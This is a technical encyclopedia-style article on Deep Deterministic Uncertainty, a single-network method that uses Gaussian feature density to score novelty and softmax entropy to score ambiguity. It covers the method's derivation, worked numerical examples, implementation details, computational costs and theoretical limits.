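# Deep Deterministic Uncertainty: Gaussian feature density as a novelty score and softmax entropy as an ambiguity score

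## Ambiguous inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the scores a classifier gives them

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) is a method for estimating how far to trust an image classifier on a particular input. From one pass through a single neural network, it computes a density score, which should be low when the input is unlike the training data, and an entropy score, which should be high when the input is familiar but has more than one plausible label. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* as a simple, less computationally demanding alternative to training several networks and measuring how much they disagree.

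A network trained to read handwritten digits outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. For a hurried pen stroke that could be a 4 or a 9, a sensible output is about 0.5 for each. The network has no output for "not a digit", and its probabilities must always sum to one, so it also describes a picture of a shoe as some mixture of digits. It might give the shoe 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9, the same output as for the pen stroke. It might also give the shoe 0.99 for 7, which would make the shoe look like a clearer digit than the pen stroke.

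Confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones matters because they call for different responses. Collecting more similar digits will not settle whether an ambiguous one is a 4 or a 9, whereas training on shoes would make shoes familiar. In active learning, a model selects unlabelled examples for a person to label. If it relies on a single uncertainty number, it can use up the labelling budget on ambiguous digits that no label will clear up. A novelty detector that relies on the same number can reject an ordinary but badly written digit as unfamiliar.

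### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and more data can remove it. In Mukhoti and colleagues' test, epistemic uncertainty is high at an input unlike anything the model has seen and falls once that input is added to the training set and the model is updated, while aleatoric uncertainty does not change. An ambiguous input has more than one plausible label. A novel input is unlike the training data, and much of the literature calls it out-of-distribution (OOD).

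Aleatoric uncertainty is defined only for inputs that the data source could produce. The probability of a label y given an input x is p(x, y) / p(x). If the source of digits never produces shoes, then p(x) is zero for a shoe and the ratio is undefined. So when a digit classifier assigns probabilities to a shoe, their spread can't estimate how ambiguous the shoe is as a digit, because that quantity doesn't exist.

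The distinction between the two uncertainties is also less firm than their definitions suggest. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of model and the information it receives. For example, a network that sees only the finished image cannot tell whether the ambiguous stroke is a 4 or a 9, but it might if it also received the order of the pen movements, recorded on a tablet.

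The usual way to turn a classifier's output into one number is softmax entropy. Softmax is the function that converts the network's raw outputs into probabilities, and the entropy of those probabilities is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

summed over the classes c. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. An output of 0.5 and 0.5 on two digits has an entropy of 1 bit. An output of 0.99 and 0.01 has about 0.08 bits, and equal probabilities on all ten digits have about 3.3 bits, the maximum. The formula uses nothing except the probabilities, so it cannot register why they are spread out.

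### What several networks reveal

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained separately from its own random starting point. Training pulls them all towards similar answers where there is data. Where there is none, nothing forces them to agree. That makes it possible to split the uncertainty with an identity from information theory:

predictive entropy = mutual information + expected entropy.

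Predictive entropy is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. Expected entropy is the average of the networks' individual entropies and measures aleatoric uncertainty, at least for familiar inputs. Predictive entropy minus expected entropy is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which measures epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all the networks output the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The following example uses two networks and two possible digits, with illustrative figures in bits.

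| Input | Network A: P(4), P(9) | Network B: P(4), P(9) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous stroke | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Shoe | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Another novel picture | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 and 0.5 in every row, so predictive entropy is the same for all of them. Mutual information clearly distinguishes the shoe. The last row shows a known weakness, which Gillis and Trappenberg report from work by Wimmer and colleagues in 2023. When the networks favour different digits, each with low confidence, most of the total uncertainty falls in the aleatoric column and mutual information stays low. An ensemble is therefore a useful reference for epistemic uncertainty, but it still gives only an estimate.

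The shoe row also shows the problem with using one network. Either network alone gives the shoe an entropy of 0.08 bits, far below the 1 bit it gives the ambiguous stroke, so the novel input looks safer. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two inputs have the same predictive entropy and one has higher mutual information. That input must have lower expected entropy, because predictive entropy is the sum of the two. Expected entropy is an average over networks, so at least one network must give the more novel input the lower softmax entropy. Therefore, where an ensemble's mutual information puts novel inputs in the right order, a single network's softmax entropy can't be relied on to do the same. The proof does not show that most networks get the order wrong, and the authors say that not every architecture will behave this way.

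"Deep Deterministic Uncertainty" gives an example with five networks trained on one-dimensional data with two labels. Both labels occur around −4 and 4, so inputs there are ambiguous, and the training data has no points between −2 and 2. Softmax entropy was high around −4 and 4, as it should be. Between −2 and 2 the networks disagreed, and their individual entropies ranged from low to high. The ensemble's mutual information was high only between −2 and 2, while its predictive entropy was high both there and at the ambiguous points.

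An ensemble of five networks, a common size according to Gillis and Trappenberg, needs five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage. DDU is an attempt to get the same two pieces of information from one network.

### How researchers grade the two scores

Most of the evidence about DDU comes as one of two measures, and each has a blind spot that bears on the argument.

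The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In novelty detection the positives are usually novel inputs and the negatives familiar ones, so 50% is chance and 100% means that every novel input scores above every familiar one. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it depends heavily on which inputs are used as negatives. If the familiar test images are all clean and easy, almost none of them have high aleatoric uncertainty, and a score that mixes up ambiguity and novelty can still have an excellent AUROC. Mukhoti and colleagues offer this as the reason why predictive entropy looked so good in earlier work, which mostly used carefully curated image collections. Of ten papers on novelty detection that they list, only two tried mutual information.

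Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. If a classifier is 80% confident on a hundred images and right on seventy of them, that bin has a gap of ten percentage points. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses ECE to measure how well softmax entropy captures aleatoric uncertainty. The measure is indirect, because a classifier that gave every digit a probability of 10% on every image would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set but would not distinguish a clear 4 from an unclear one. Gillis and Trappenberg add that ECE changes with the choice of bins.

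### Why the density needs features that register novelty

DDU computes its novelty score from the network's features. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the final layer turns those features into class scores. If the training digits fill certain regions of this feature space, an input whose features land in an empty region is probably novel. To measure this, DDU fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features of the training images. The density that these Gaussians give to a new input's features is its feature density. This fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because adding shoes to the training set would fill the region where shoes land and raise their density.

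Feature density can identify a shoe as novel only if the network gives it different features from the digits. Training only rewards a classifier for telling digits apart, so the network may discard information that doesn't help with that task. If the features record little more than a closed loop above a straight tail, any picture with a loop and a tail will have features like those of a 9, even if it shows a shoe. Mapping novel inputs onto the same features as training inputs is called feature collapse. Such a shoe has the same density as a real 9, and a better density estimator would not help, because the features no longer contain the information that distinguished the shoe.

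Features can also have the opposite problem and react so strongly to trivial changes that an ordinary new 4 lands far from every training 4. DDU therefore needs features that are sensitive enough to keep different inputs apart and smooth enough to keep similar ones together. To encourage both properties, it uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input.

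Even with perfect features, density would be a poor measure of ambiguity, so DDU keeps the softmax layer and uses its entropy instead. If the training set contains many digits that could be a 4 or a 9, a new digit of that kind falls in a well-populated region of feature space and gets a high density, much as a clear digit does.

### From Mahalanobis distances to DDU

Almost every component of DDU existed before it. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian to each class's features, with one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, and scored a new input x by its distance to the nearest class mean μ:

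M(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ),

where f(x) is the feature vector. This is the (squared) Mahalanobis distance. It measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a step in a direction where training features hardly vary counts for more than an equal step where they vary a lot. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recounts, Lee and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by using these distances to classify images, and did about as well as softmax or better.

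Their detector nudged each test image slightly towards the nearest class before scoring it, repeated the calculation at several layers, and combined the results with weights from a logistic regression. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty points out that the detector also relied on a held-out sample of novel data for tuning, which is awkward when the difficulty is not knowing what novel data will look like. The paper suggests that these extra steps may have compensated for unconstrained features, which is plausible.

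In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) estimated both kinds of uncertainty from the distribution of a network's internal representations, without added regularization. They found that densities at shallow layers gave more conservative epistemic estimates, while densities at deeper layers behaved more like established methods that need more computation. Mukhoti and colleagues object that this approach does not address feature collapse and uses one estimator for both kinds of uncertainty.

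Two other methods from 2020 did constrain the features. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with distances to one centre point per class. A handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 lands between two centres, and because the closeness score decays exponentially with distance, the digit appears far from both, as an unfamiliar input such as a shoe would. Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), by Liu and colleagues, uses spectral normalization to keep distances meaningful and puts an approximate Gaussian process, a probabilistic model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, at the output. Its standard variance estimate does not separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Sampling from the output could separate them in theory, but this requires a model of how the classes vary together, which SNGP lacks.

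DDU keeps the spectral normalization from SNGP but drops its special output layer. The network is trained as an ordinary softmax classifier, and a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix is then fitted to the features of each class. The preprint appeared in 2021, and Mukhoti and colleagues published the final version at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2023. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) builds on DDU by adding feature density and spectral normalization to methods whose networks output a distribution over class probabilities. The software library in *probly* (2026) implements DDU, also using feature density to score novelty and softmax entropy to score ambiguity, and does not combine the two scores into a total.

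### What its authors claim for DDU

The paper's boldest claim is that one network with a feature density does as well as a deep ensemble on several novelty-detection benchmarks and in active learning, and better than DUQ and SNGP. Gillis and Trappenberg put DDU and its relatives in their top category for detecting novel inputs, level with ensembles, but the evidence they cite for that rating is the DDU paper itself. They also cite a 2022 study in which Postels and colleagues warn that estimates of epistemic uncertainty from single networks are sensitive to architecture and training choices.

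Deep Deterministic Uncertainty describes regularized features as crucial and suggests that their absence may explain why earlier density methods had limited success. The regularization combines residual connections with spectral normalization, and evidence that the combination works does not show that both are necessary.

The authors claim that DDU disentangles aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The user checks the feature density first and, if it is low, treats the input as novel and disregards the softmax output. If the density is high, the user then uses the softmax entropy to separate clear inputs from ambiguous ones. Separating the uncertainties in this order is a weaker property than having two scores that each respond to only one kind. It can hold even if softmax entropy is erratic on novel inputs, as the authors say it is, provided that the density identifies those inputs first.

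## How the density and the entropy are computed

DDU trains once on labelled images, then makes one more pass over the same images to fit the Gaussians. No step requires examples of novel data.

### Training the network

The loss is the standard cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to an image's label. The average loss over many images is lowest when the output probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. Suppose annotators label a certain kind of pen stroke as 4 half the time and as 9 half the time. An output of 0.5 and 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on such strokes, while an output of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31. Training therefore pushes the output for these strokes towards an even split, which is why softmax entropy can measure ambiguity.

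The optimizer settings are standard too. For Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes many ambiguous ones, Mukhoti and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent for 50 passes through the data. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by 10 at passes 25 and 40. The network differs from a standard one only in small changes to its layers.

A residual network consists of blocks that compute x′ = x + r(x), where x is the block's input and r is a few convolutional layers. Some blocks also halve the height and width of the image, which makes r(x) smaller than x. Residual networks usually shrink x to match with a 1×1 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, so the result depends only on the top-left pixel of each 2×2 patch. DDU averages each patch instead. For a patch with the values 1, 5, 9 and 5, the usual convolution uses only the 1, whereas the average is 5 and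 rises to 6 if the 9 becomes 13. Averaging still loses information, since a patch of four 5s also gives 5, but every pixel affects the result.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty also replaces the standard activation function, ReLU, with leaky ReLU. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so −1 and −50 become identical. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by 0.01, which keeps them distinct, as −0.01 and −0.5.

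Spectral normalization acts on the convolutional weights. Let W be a layer's weights in matrix form. The largest singular value of W, written σ, is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen an input vector. If σ exceeds a chosen limit c, the method shrinks the whole matrix:

W ← W · min(1, c/σ).

An exact calculation of σ at every update would be slow, so DDU uses power iteration, which keeps a running guess u and refines it:

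v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u = Wv / ‖Wv‖, then σ ≈ uᵀWv.

Each repetition brings v closer to the direction that W stretches most. DDU performs one repetition per weight update, which is usually enough because the weights change little between updates and the next repetition starts from the stored u.

For example, a matrix might stretch one direction by 6 and another by 1, with a limit of 3. Starting from a u that points equally in both directions, one repetition estimates σ as 5.92. Rescaling by 3/5.92 leaves stretches of 3.04 and 0.51. The estimate can fall short of σ but never exceed it, so a layer can end slightly over the limit. The rescaling also shrinks the direction that was already well within the limit.

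Deep Deterministic Uncertainty used a limit of 3 in the Dirty-MNIST runs, chosen by cross-validation. It computed σ exactly for 1×1 convolutions and approximately for 3×3 convolutions. The limit is meant to stop r(x) from cancelling the x it is added to, so that the features roughly preserve distances between inputs.

### Fitting one Gaussian per class

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Every training image goes through the network once, and the output of the last convolutional layer becomes its feature vector z, a list of D numbers. D is 512 for ResNet-18, the network in the Dirty-MNIST runs, and 640 for Wide-ResNet-28-10, a larger residual network. For a class c that has N_c of the N training images, the fit consists of a mean, a covariance matrix and a prior:

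μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σ z

S_c = (1/(N_c − 1)) · Σ (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ

π_c = N_c / N

Both sums run over the images of class c. These are averages, so the fit needs no tuning and no search that could stop at a poor solution. The labels already assign each image to a Gaussian, so the fit doesn't need expectation maximization, an iterative method for estimating such assignments. Mukhoti and colleagues say they chose Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) for this simplicity, and they accept that a more flexible estimator, such as a normalizing flow, might describe the features better. The fit uses every label as given, so a mislabelled image shifts and stretches the wrong Gaussian.

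Mukhoti and colleagues compared separate covariance matrices for each class with a single shared one, as in the earlier Mahalanobis detector. The shared matrix did better only when the novel images came from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Separate matrices did clearly better in the other comparisons, but they need more data per class.

The density of a new input's features is the sum of the class densities, weighted by the priors:

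q(z) = Σ π_c · N(z; μ_c, S_c), summed over the classes,

where the log density of a single Gaussian is

log N(z; μ_c, S_c) = −½ [ (z − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + log det S_c + D log 2π ].

The first term in the brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean. The second depends on the volume the class occupies, so a class with widely scattered features gives a lower density even at its own mean. Because q(z) is a sum over classes, an input counts as familiar if it is close to any one of them.

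Software works with log q(z) because q(z) itself is often too small to store. With hundreds of features, log densities below −1,000 are common, and a standard double-precision number can't represent e to the power of −1,000.

Log densities have no natural zero, and they can be positive. If all 512 features of a class varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the log density at the class mean would be about 1,890. Multiplying every feature by ten would lower every log density by about 1,180 without changing the ranking of any two inputs. A threshold from one trained network is therefore not valid for another, even if both have the same design and training images.

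### Computing the softmax entropy

The entropy comes from the same pass through the network. Softmax turns the final layer's class scores, written a_c, into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(a_c / T) / Σ exp(a_k / T), summed over all classes k.

From here on, entropies use natural logarithms, which give them in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

An ordinary classifier has a temperature of T = 1. Temperature scaling, which is optional, chooses another T on held-out labelled images so that the classifier's confidence better matches its accuracy. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, T = 1 gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and an entropy of 0.09 nats, while T = 2 gives 0.88 and 0.12 and an entropy of 0.37 nats. Changing T does not affect the predicted class or the density, which is computed from the features before T is applied, so a user can recalibrate the ambiguity score without refitting anything.

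The fitted Gaussians could also give class probabilities, π_c · N(z; μ_c, S_c) / q(z). DDU uses the softmax probabilities instead, because the Gaussian parameters that best describe where features lie are generally not the ones that best predict labels.

### The decision rule

The published algorithm sets a threshold for each score and checks density first. If the density is below its threshold, the algorithm returns −q(z) as the epistemic uncertainty and leaves the aleatoric uncertainty blank. If the density is above it, the algorithm labels a high-entropy input "ambiguous", and for a low-entropy input it returns the entropy and an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

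Setting epistemic uncertainty to zero above the density threshold is a simplification. An input just above the threshold gets the same value as one at the centre of a class, and the output jumps at the threshold even though the underlying score does not. A user who wants to rank inputs can skip the rule and keep log q(z) and the entropy as separate scores.

Both thresholds come from the training set. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty describes all points with a density "lower than 99% quantile" as novel. This probably means the 1% quantile, which is the density that 99% of training points exceed, so the rule flags 1% of the training images by construction. Read literally, the rule would label 99% of the training points as novel, because only 1% have a density above the 99% quantile.

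### Two classes in two dimensions

An example with two features and two classes, the digits 4 and 9, shows the calculation. The Gaussian for 4 has its mean at (0, 0), and the Gaussian for 9 has its mean at (4, 0). Both have a variance of 1 in each direction and no correlation, and each class has a prior of one half. For simplicity, we assume that the softmax layer has learned the class probabilities these Gaussians imply. Its scores are then 8 − 4z₁ for the 4 and 0 for the 9, where z₁ is the first feature.

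| Features | Log density | Entropy (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean of the 4s | −2.53 | 0.003 | familiar and clear |
| (2, 0), halfway between the means | −3.84 | 0.69 | familiar and ambiguous |
| (0, 6), far from both | −20.5 | 0.003 | novel |

At (0, 0) nearly all the density comes from the 4s. A two-dimensional Gaussian of this shape has a log density of −1.84 at its mean, and the prior of one half lowers this by 0.69. At (2, 0) each mean is two units away, which lowers each class's log density by 2, but the two classes contribute equally, so adding them cancels the prior's factor of one half. At (0, 6) the distance lowers the log density by 18.

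The softmax scores don't depend on the second feature, because it doesn't help to tell 4s from 9s, so the entropy at (0, 6) is the same as at (0, 0). The classifier gives the point at (0, 6) a probability of 0.9997 of being a 4, and the density is the only sign that something is wrong.

In a single two-dimensional Gaussian, 1% of points have a log density more than 4.61 (the logarithm of 100) below the value at the mean. The 1% threshold is therefore about −2.53 − 4.61, or −7.1. This calculation ignores the overlap between the two classes, and including it raises the threshold slightly, to about −6.8. With either threshold, (0, 0) and (2, 0) pass and (0, 6) fails.

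If the mean of the 9s moves to (10, 0) and nothing else changes, the midpoint between the means is (5, 0). It is still maximally ambiguous, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. But each mean is now five units away, so the midpoint's log density is −1.84 − 12.5, or about −14.3. This is below the threshold of −7.1, so the rule labels the point novel without checking its entropy. The midpoint's log density falls below the threshold once the means are more than about 6.5 standard deviations apart.

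The Gaussians end up this far apart when the training set has few inputs between the classes. In that case the result is defensible, because a stroke halfway between a 4 and a 9 is unlike the training data. But the stroke is also ambiguous, and the rule can label it only as unfamiliar. A user who needs to find ambiguous inputs would miss it. This is more likely with a carefully curated training set, where someone has removed the doubtful cases.

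Suppose the training set also includes ambiguous strokes, so that half of each class's images lie around (5, 0), with labels split evenly between 4 and 9, while the clear 4s stay around (0, 0) and the clear 9s around (10, 0). The fitted class means move to (2.5, 0) and (7.5, 0), and the variance along the first feature rises from 1 to 7.25. The log density at the midpoint rises from −14.3 to −3.3, above the −3.9 at (0, 0). An ambiguous stroke at the midpoint therefore passes the density check, and the softmax entropy then measures its ambiguity, as intended.

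The wider Gaussians can also make the rule miss novel points. The point (−4, 0) is four standard deviations from the nearest group of training images. Its log density was −10.5 before the change, so the rule flagged it. Its log density is now −6.4, above the threshold, which is still about −7.1, so the rule treats it as familiar. One Gaussian can't match the shape of two separate clumps of images, and when it is stretched to cover both, it also covers empty space at the ends.

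### Classes with few images for the number of features

In two dimensions, the 1% threshold set on the training images also flags about 1% of new images from the same source. With hundreds of features, it flags more than 1%. Each covariance matrix fits the training images it was computed from too closely, so new images of the same class lie farther from the class mean than the training images do.

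A calculation for ideal Gaussian features shows roughly how large this effect is. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 5,000 training images per class, and Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features. The average squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean would be about 640 for the training images and about 734 for new images of the same class. The training distances would vary so little that more than half of the new images would fall beyond the 1% threshold. The true share will differ because real features are not exactly Gaussian. Setting the threshold on held-out familiar images avoids the problem. The problem affects the AUROC less, because the AUROC normally compares familiar and novel images that were both left out of training.

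The problem becomes severe when a class has no more images than features. Suppose a class in the two-dimensional example has only two training images, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Its variance is 2 along the first feature and 0 along the second. The covariance matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse and its determinant is zero, so the log density is undefined. In general, N_c images span at most N_c − 1 directions around their mean, so a class needs at least D + 1 images for an invertible matrix.

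The usual fix is to add a small number ε to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. In a direction where the training images did not vary, a deviation of δ then lowers a new input's log density by δ²/(2ε). For a deviation of 0.1, the reduction is 50 million if ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.05 if ε is 0.1. The scale of the scores therefore depends mostly on ε, which carries no information about the images.

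*Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.ddu*, from Amazon Web Services' uncertainty library Fortuna, adapts the original DDU code and selects ε by trying values in increasing order. It starts with zero, then tries the smallest normal double-precision number, then powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.1, and stops at the first value for which the log densities at the class means are valid numbers. This test catches outright arithmetic failures but misses a matrix that rounding errors have made barely invertible. Such a matrix can pass with an ε of zero and then produce enormous scores.

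The documentation for AWS Fortuna describes a density weighted by the class priors, as in the published formula, but the code adds the class densities without those weights. If all classes have the same number of images, this shifts every log density by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If the classes are unequal, inputs near a rare class get a higher density than they would under the formula. The code also replaces any log density that is not a valid number with 0. Real log densities can lie far above or below 0, so such an input could look either novel or familiar.

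To check the method, Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST in the DDU paper and measured the log density of ordinary test digits. The averages were about −2.7 × 10¹⁴ with 1% of the data, −7.9 × 10¹³ with 2% and −1,279 with 10%. Singular covariance matrices probably explain the first two values. The full training set has 120,000 images in ten classes, so the subsets contain roughly 120, 240 and 1,200 images per class. Only the largest has more images per class than the network has features (512).

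Deep Deterministic Uncertainty takes the rising density as a sign that the score behaves like epistemic uncertainty, which should fall as data accumulates. The density does move in the right direction, but most of the jump from 2% to 10% probably comes from the covariance matrices becoming invertible, so the size of the jump is poor evidence of how much the network learned. At the two smaller training set sizes, a threshold taken from the training images would likely have rejected nearly every new digit.

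Having too few images doesn't always produce such extreme values. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, which gives about 500 images per class for the same 512 features, the average was −1,715. The size of ε and the rounding errors may explain the difference.

Many of the experiments on DDU have fewer training images per class than features. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, while Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features. ImageNet has at most 1,300 per class, while ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. In the active-learning trials on digits, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled images and stopped at 300, an average of 30 per class. In all these cases the unmodified covariance matrices are singular, and with a small ε the density mostly measures how far an input lies outside the directions that a class's training images span. This can still be a useful way to rank inputs, but it differs from the density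 in the two-dimensional example, which falls off smoothly, and its success depends less on whether the features are Gaussian.

### What the calculation costs

Fitting takes on the order of ND² + CD³ operations, where C is the number of classes. Computing the covariance matrices accounts for the ND² term, because each of the N images contributes to D² entries, and inverting one D×D matrix per class accounts for the CD³ term. Scoring a new input takes on the order of CD² operations, since it requires a multiplication by each class's inverse covariance matrix.

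For CIFAR-10 and Wide-ResNet-28-10, fitting the Gaussians takes about 23 billion operations and is done only once. Evaluating the density for each new image then takes about 4 million operations, which is negligible next to the billions in the network itself.

Mukhoti and colleagues also timed DDU on semantic segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Fitting a separate Gaussian for every pixel position and class would have taken a great deal of computation. They found that features of the same class are similar wherever they occur in the image, so they treated each pixel as a separate training example and fitted one Gaussian per class. DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, an ordinary softmax network took 275, and an ensemble of three networks took 876. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times while randomly switching off parts of it, took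 1,577 milliseconds with five runs. DDU does everything the softmax network does and also computes a density, so its slightly shorter time must come from the implementation or the measurement.

The advantage shrinks when there are many classes and many features. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, CD² is about 4.2 billion, roughly the number of operations ResNet-50 itself needs for one image. The inverse matrices would take up about 17 gigabytes in single precision, compared with about 0.1 gigabytes for the weights of ResNet-50. Storing only half of each symmetric matrix would halve the 17 gigabytes. At this scale, DDU still needs less computation per image than five networks, but far more storage.

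## What theory says about regularized features and the two scores

The theoretical case for DDU's density score begins with what the network does to distances. Mukhoti and colleagues want the network to be bi-Lipschitz, which means that it neither shrinks nor stretches distances beyond fixed factors. For every pair of inputs x and y,

K_L · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x − y‖,

where f(x) is the feature vector and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth.

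### The distance bound for residual blocks

A residual block computes h(x) = x + r(x). Suppose the branch r has a Lipschitz constant of α, which means that r(x) and r(y) are never more than α times as far apart as x and y. If the change in r points the same way as the change in x, the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + α. If it points the opposite way, it cancels at most a fraction α of the distance. So

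(1 − α)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − y‖.

The lower bound is positive only if α is below 1. Each block rescales the distance, so L blocks change it by a factor between (1 − α)^L and (1 + α)^L. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the same bound, so it sets the limit on each layer below 1.

Even when the bound holds, it is very loose. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance between two images could be multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 58. One pair of images could therefore end up about 59,000 times as far apart as another pair that started at the same distance. An α of 0.1 would narrow the range to between 0.35 and 2.6, but each block could then barely change its input.

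These are worst cases, and a trained network may behave much better. But a network reaches the worst case if every branch computes r(x) = −αx, since it then multiplies all distances by exactly (1 − α)^L.

### Why a limit of 3 does not secure the lower bound

The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) attributes SNGP's lower bound to residual connections and its upper bound to spectral normalization. The derivation above shows that residual connections alone don't guarantee the lower bound. If r(x) = −x, a block with a residual connection outputs zero for every input.

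A residual branch in ResNet-18 contains two convolutions whose stretch factors multiply, so the limit of 3 used for Dirty-MNIST allows an α of up to 9. A much smaller α can already destroy the distances. If the values in x are positive, two layers that each stretch by a factor of 1 can produce r(x) = −x, because the leaky ReLU between them leaves positive values unchanged. The block's output, x + r(x), is then zero for all such inputs. An α of 9 also allows each block to stretch distances up to tenfold, or up to 100 million times over the eight blocks of ResNet-18. The limit of 3 therefore guarantees no lower bound on distances, and the upper bound has little practical meaning.

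A limit below 1 reduces accuracy. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) measured 90.6% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with a limit of 0.9, and 92.5% with a limit of 3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5% with the lower limit and 95.8% with the higher one.

The true stretch can also exceed the nominal limit, because some software normalizes the kernel flattened into a matrix instead of the full convolution. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) distinguishes the stretch of the two. For example, a 3×3 kernel with nine weights of 1/3 has a norm of 1 when flattened, but it triples the brightness of a uniform grey image.

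### Batch normalization and downsampling

Most residual networks also use batch normalization, which subtracts each channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this multiplies differences by 1/√(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1, its differences are multiplied by about 10. DDU applies spectral normalization only to the convolutional weights, so batch normalization could push α above 1 even with a limit of 0.9.

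Batch normalization directly after a convolution can almost completely cancel the limit set by spectral normalization. Halving the convolution's weights halves both its outputs and their standard deviation, so batch normalization, which divides by that standard deviation, produces the same values as before. In a standard ResNet-18, batch normalization follows every convolution, so spectral normalization places almost no restriction on the functions the network can compute, though it may still affect training.

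One could limit batch normalization as well. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks diverged or failed to train when its largest stretch was forced down to 1. The paper instead uses a cap that the network learns during training, which gives an upper bound but doesn't ensure that α is below 1.

Downsampling rules out the lower bound. Wide-ResNet-28-10 reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features, and Smith and colleagues prove that no function that reduces the number of dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz over the whole input space. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous and never maps two inputs to the same point, and a theorem Brouwer published in 1911 implies that no function with both properties can reduce the number of dimensions.

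The proof also has a constructive version. Around any CIFAR-10 image there are at least 2,432 independent directions (3,072 − 640) in which a very small step hardly changes the features. Many such steps can lead to an image far from the original with nearly the same features.

Mukhoti and colleagues cite an analysis to support the claim that spectral normalization leads to bi-Lipschitz features. No choice of weights can make the features of the networks they use bi-Lipschitz over all possible inputs. A network could still preserve distances between realistic images, which make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns.

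### What survives at low frequencies

The main theoretical defence of spectral normalization comes from the same paper by Smith and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DDU. They divide an image into low frequencies, which describe broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail. A downsampling layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer followed by a step that drops pixels. If that step keeps every second pixel, the rows 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1. Dropping pixels therefore hides differences in fine detail but preserves broad ones, such as the difference between a dark left side and a bright right side.

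The residual branch might still cancel the broad differences before the pixels are dropped. Convolutions act on each frequency separately, and batch normalization rescales a whole channel, so only the ReLU mixes frequencies. Low frequencies dominate the difference between two images when the low band contains more of that difference than any other band of equal width. Smith and colleagues prove that, in this case, a ReLU cannot increase the low-frequency distance between the images. The earlier argument about residual blocks then applies to low frequencies alone, so if α is below 1, a block keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the low-frequency distance. This extends to a whole network only if low frequencies also dominate the differences between the feature maps at every stage.

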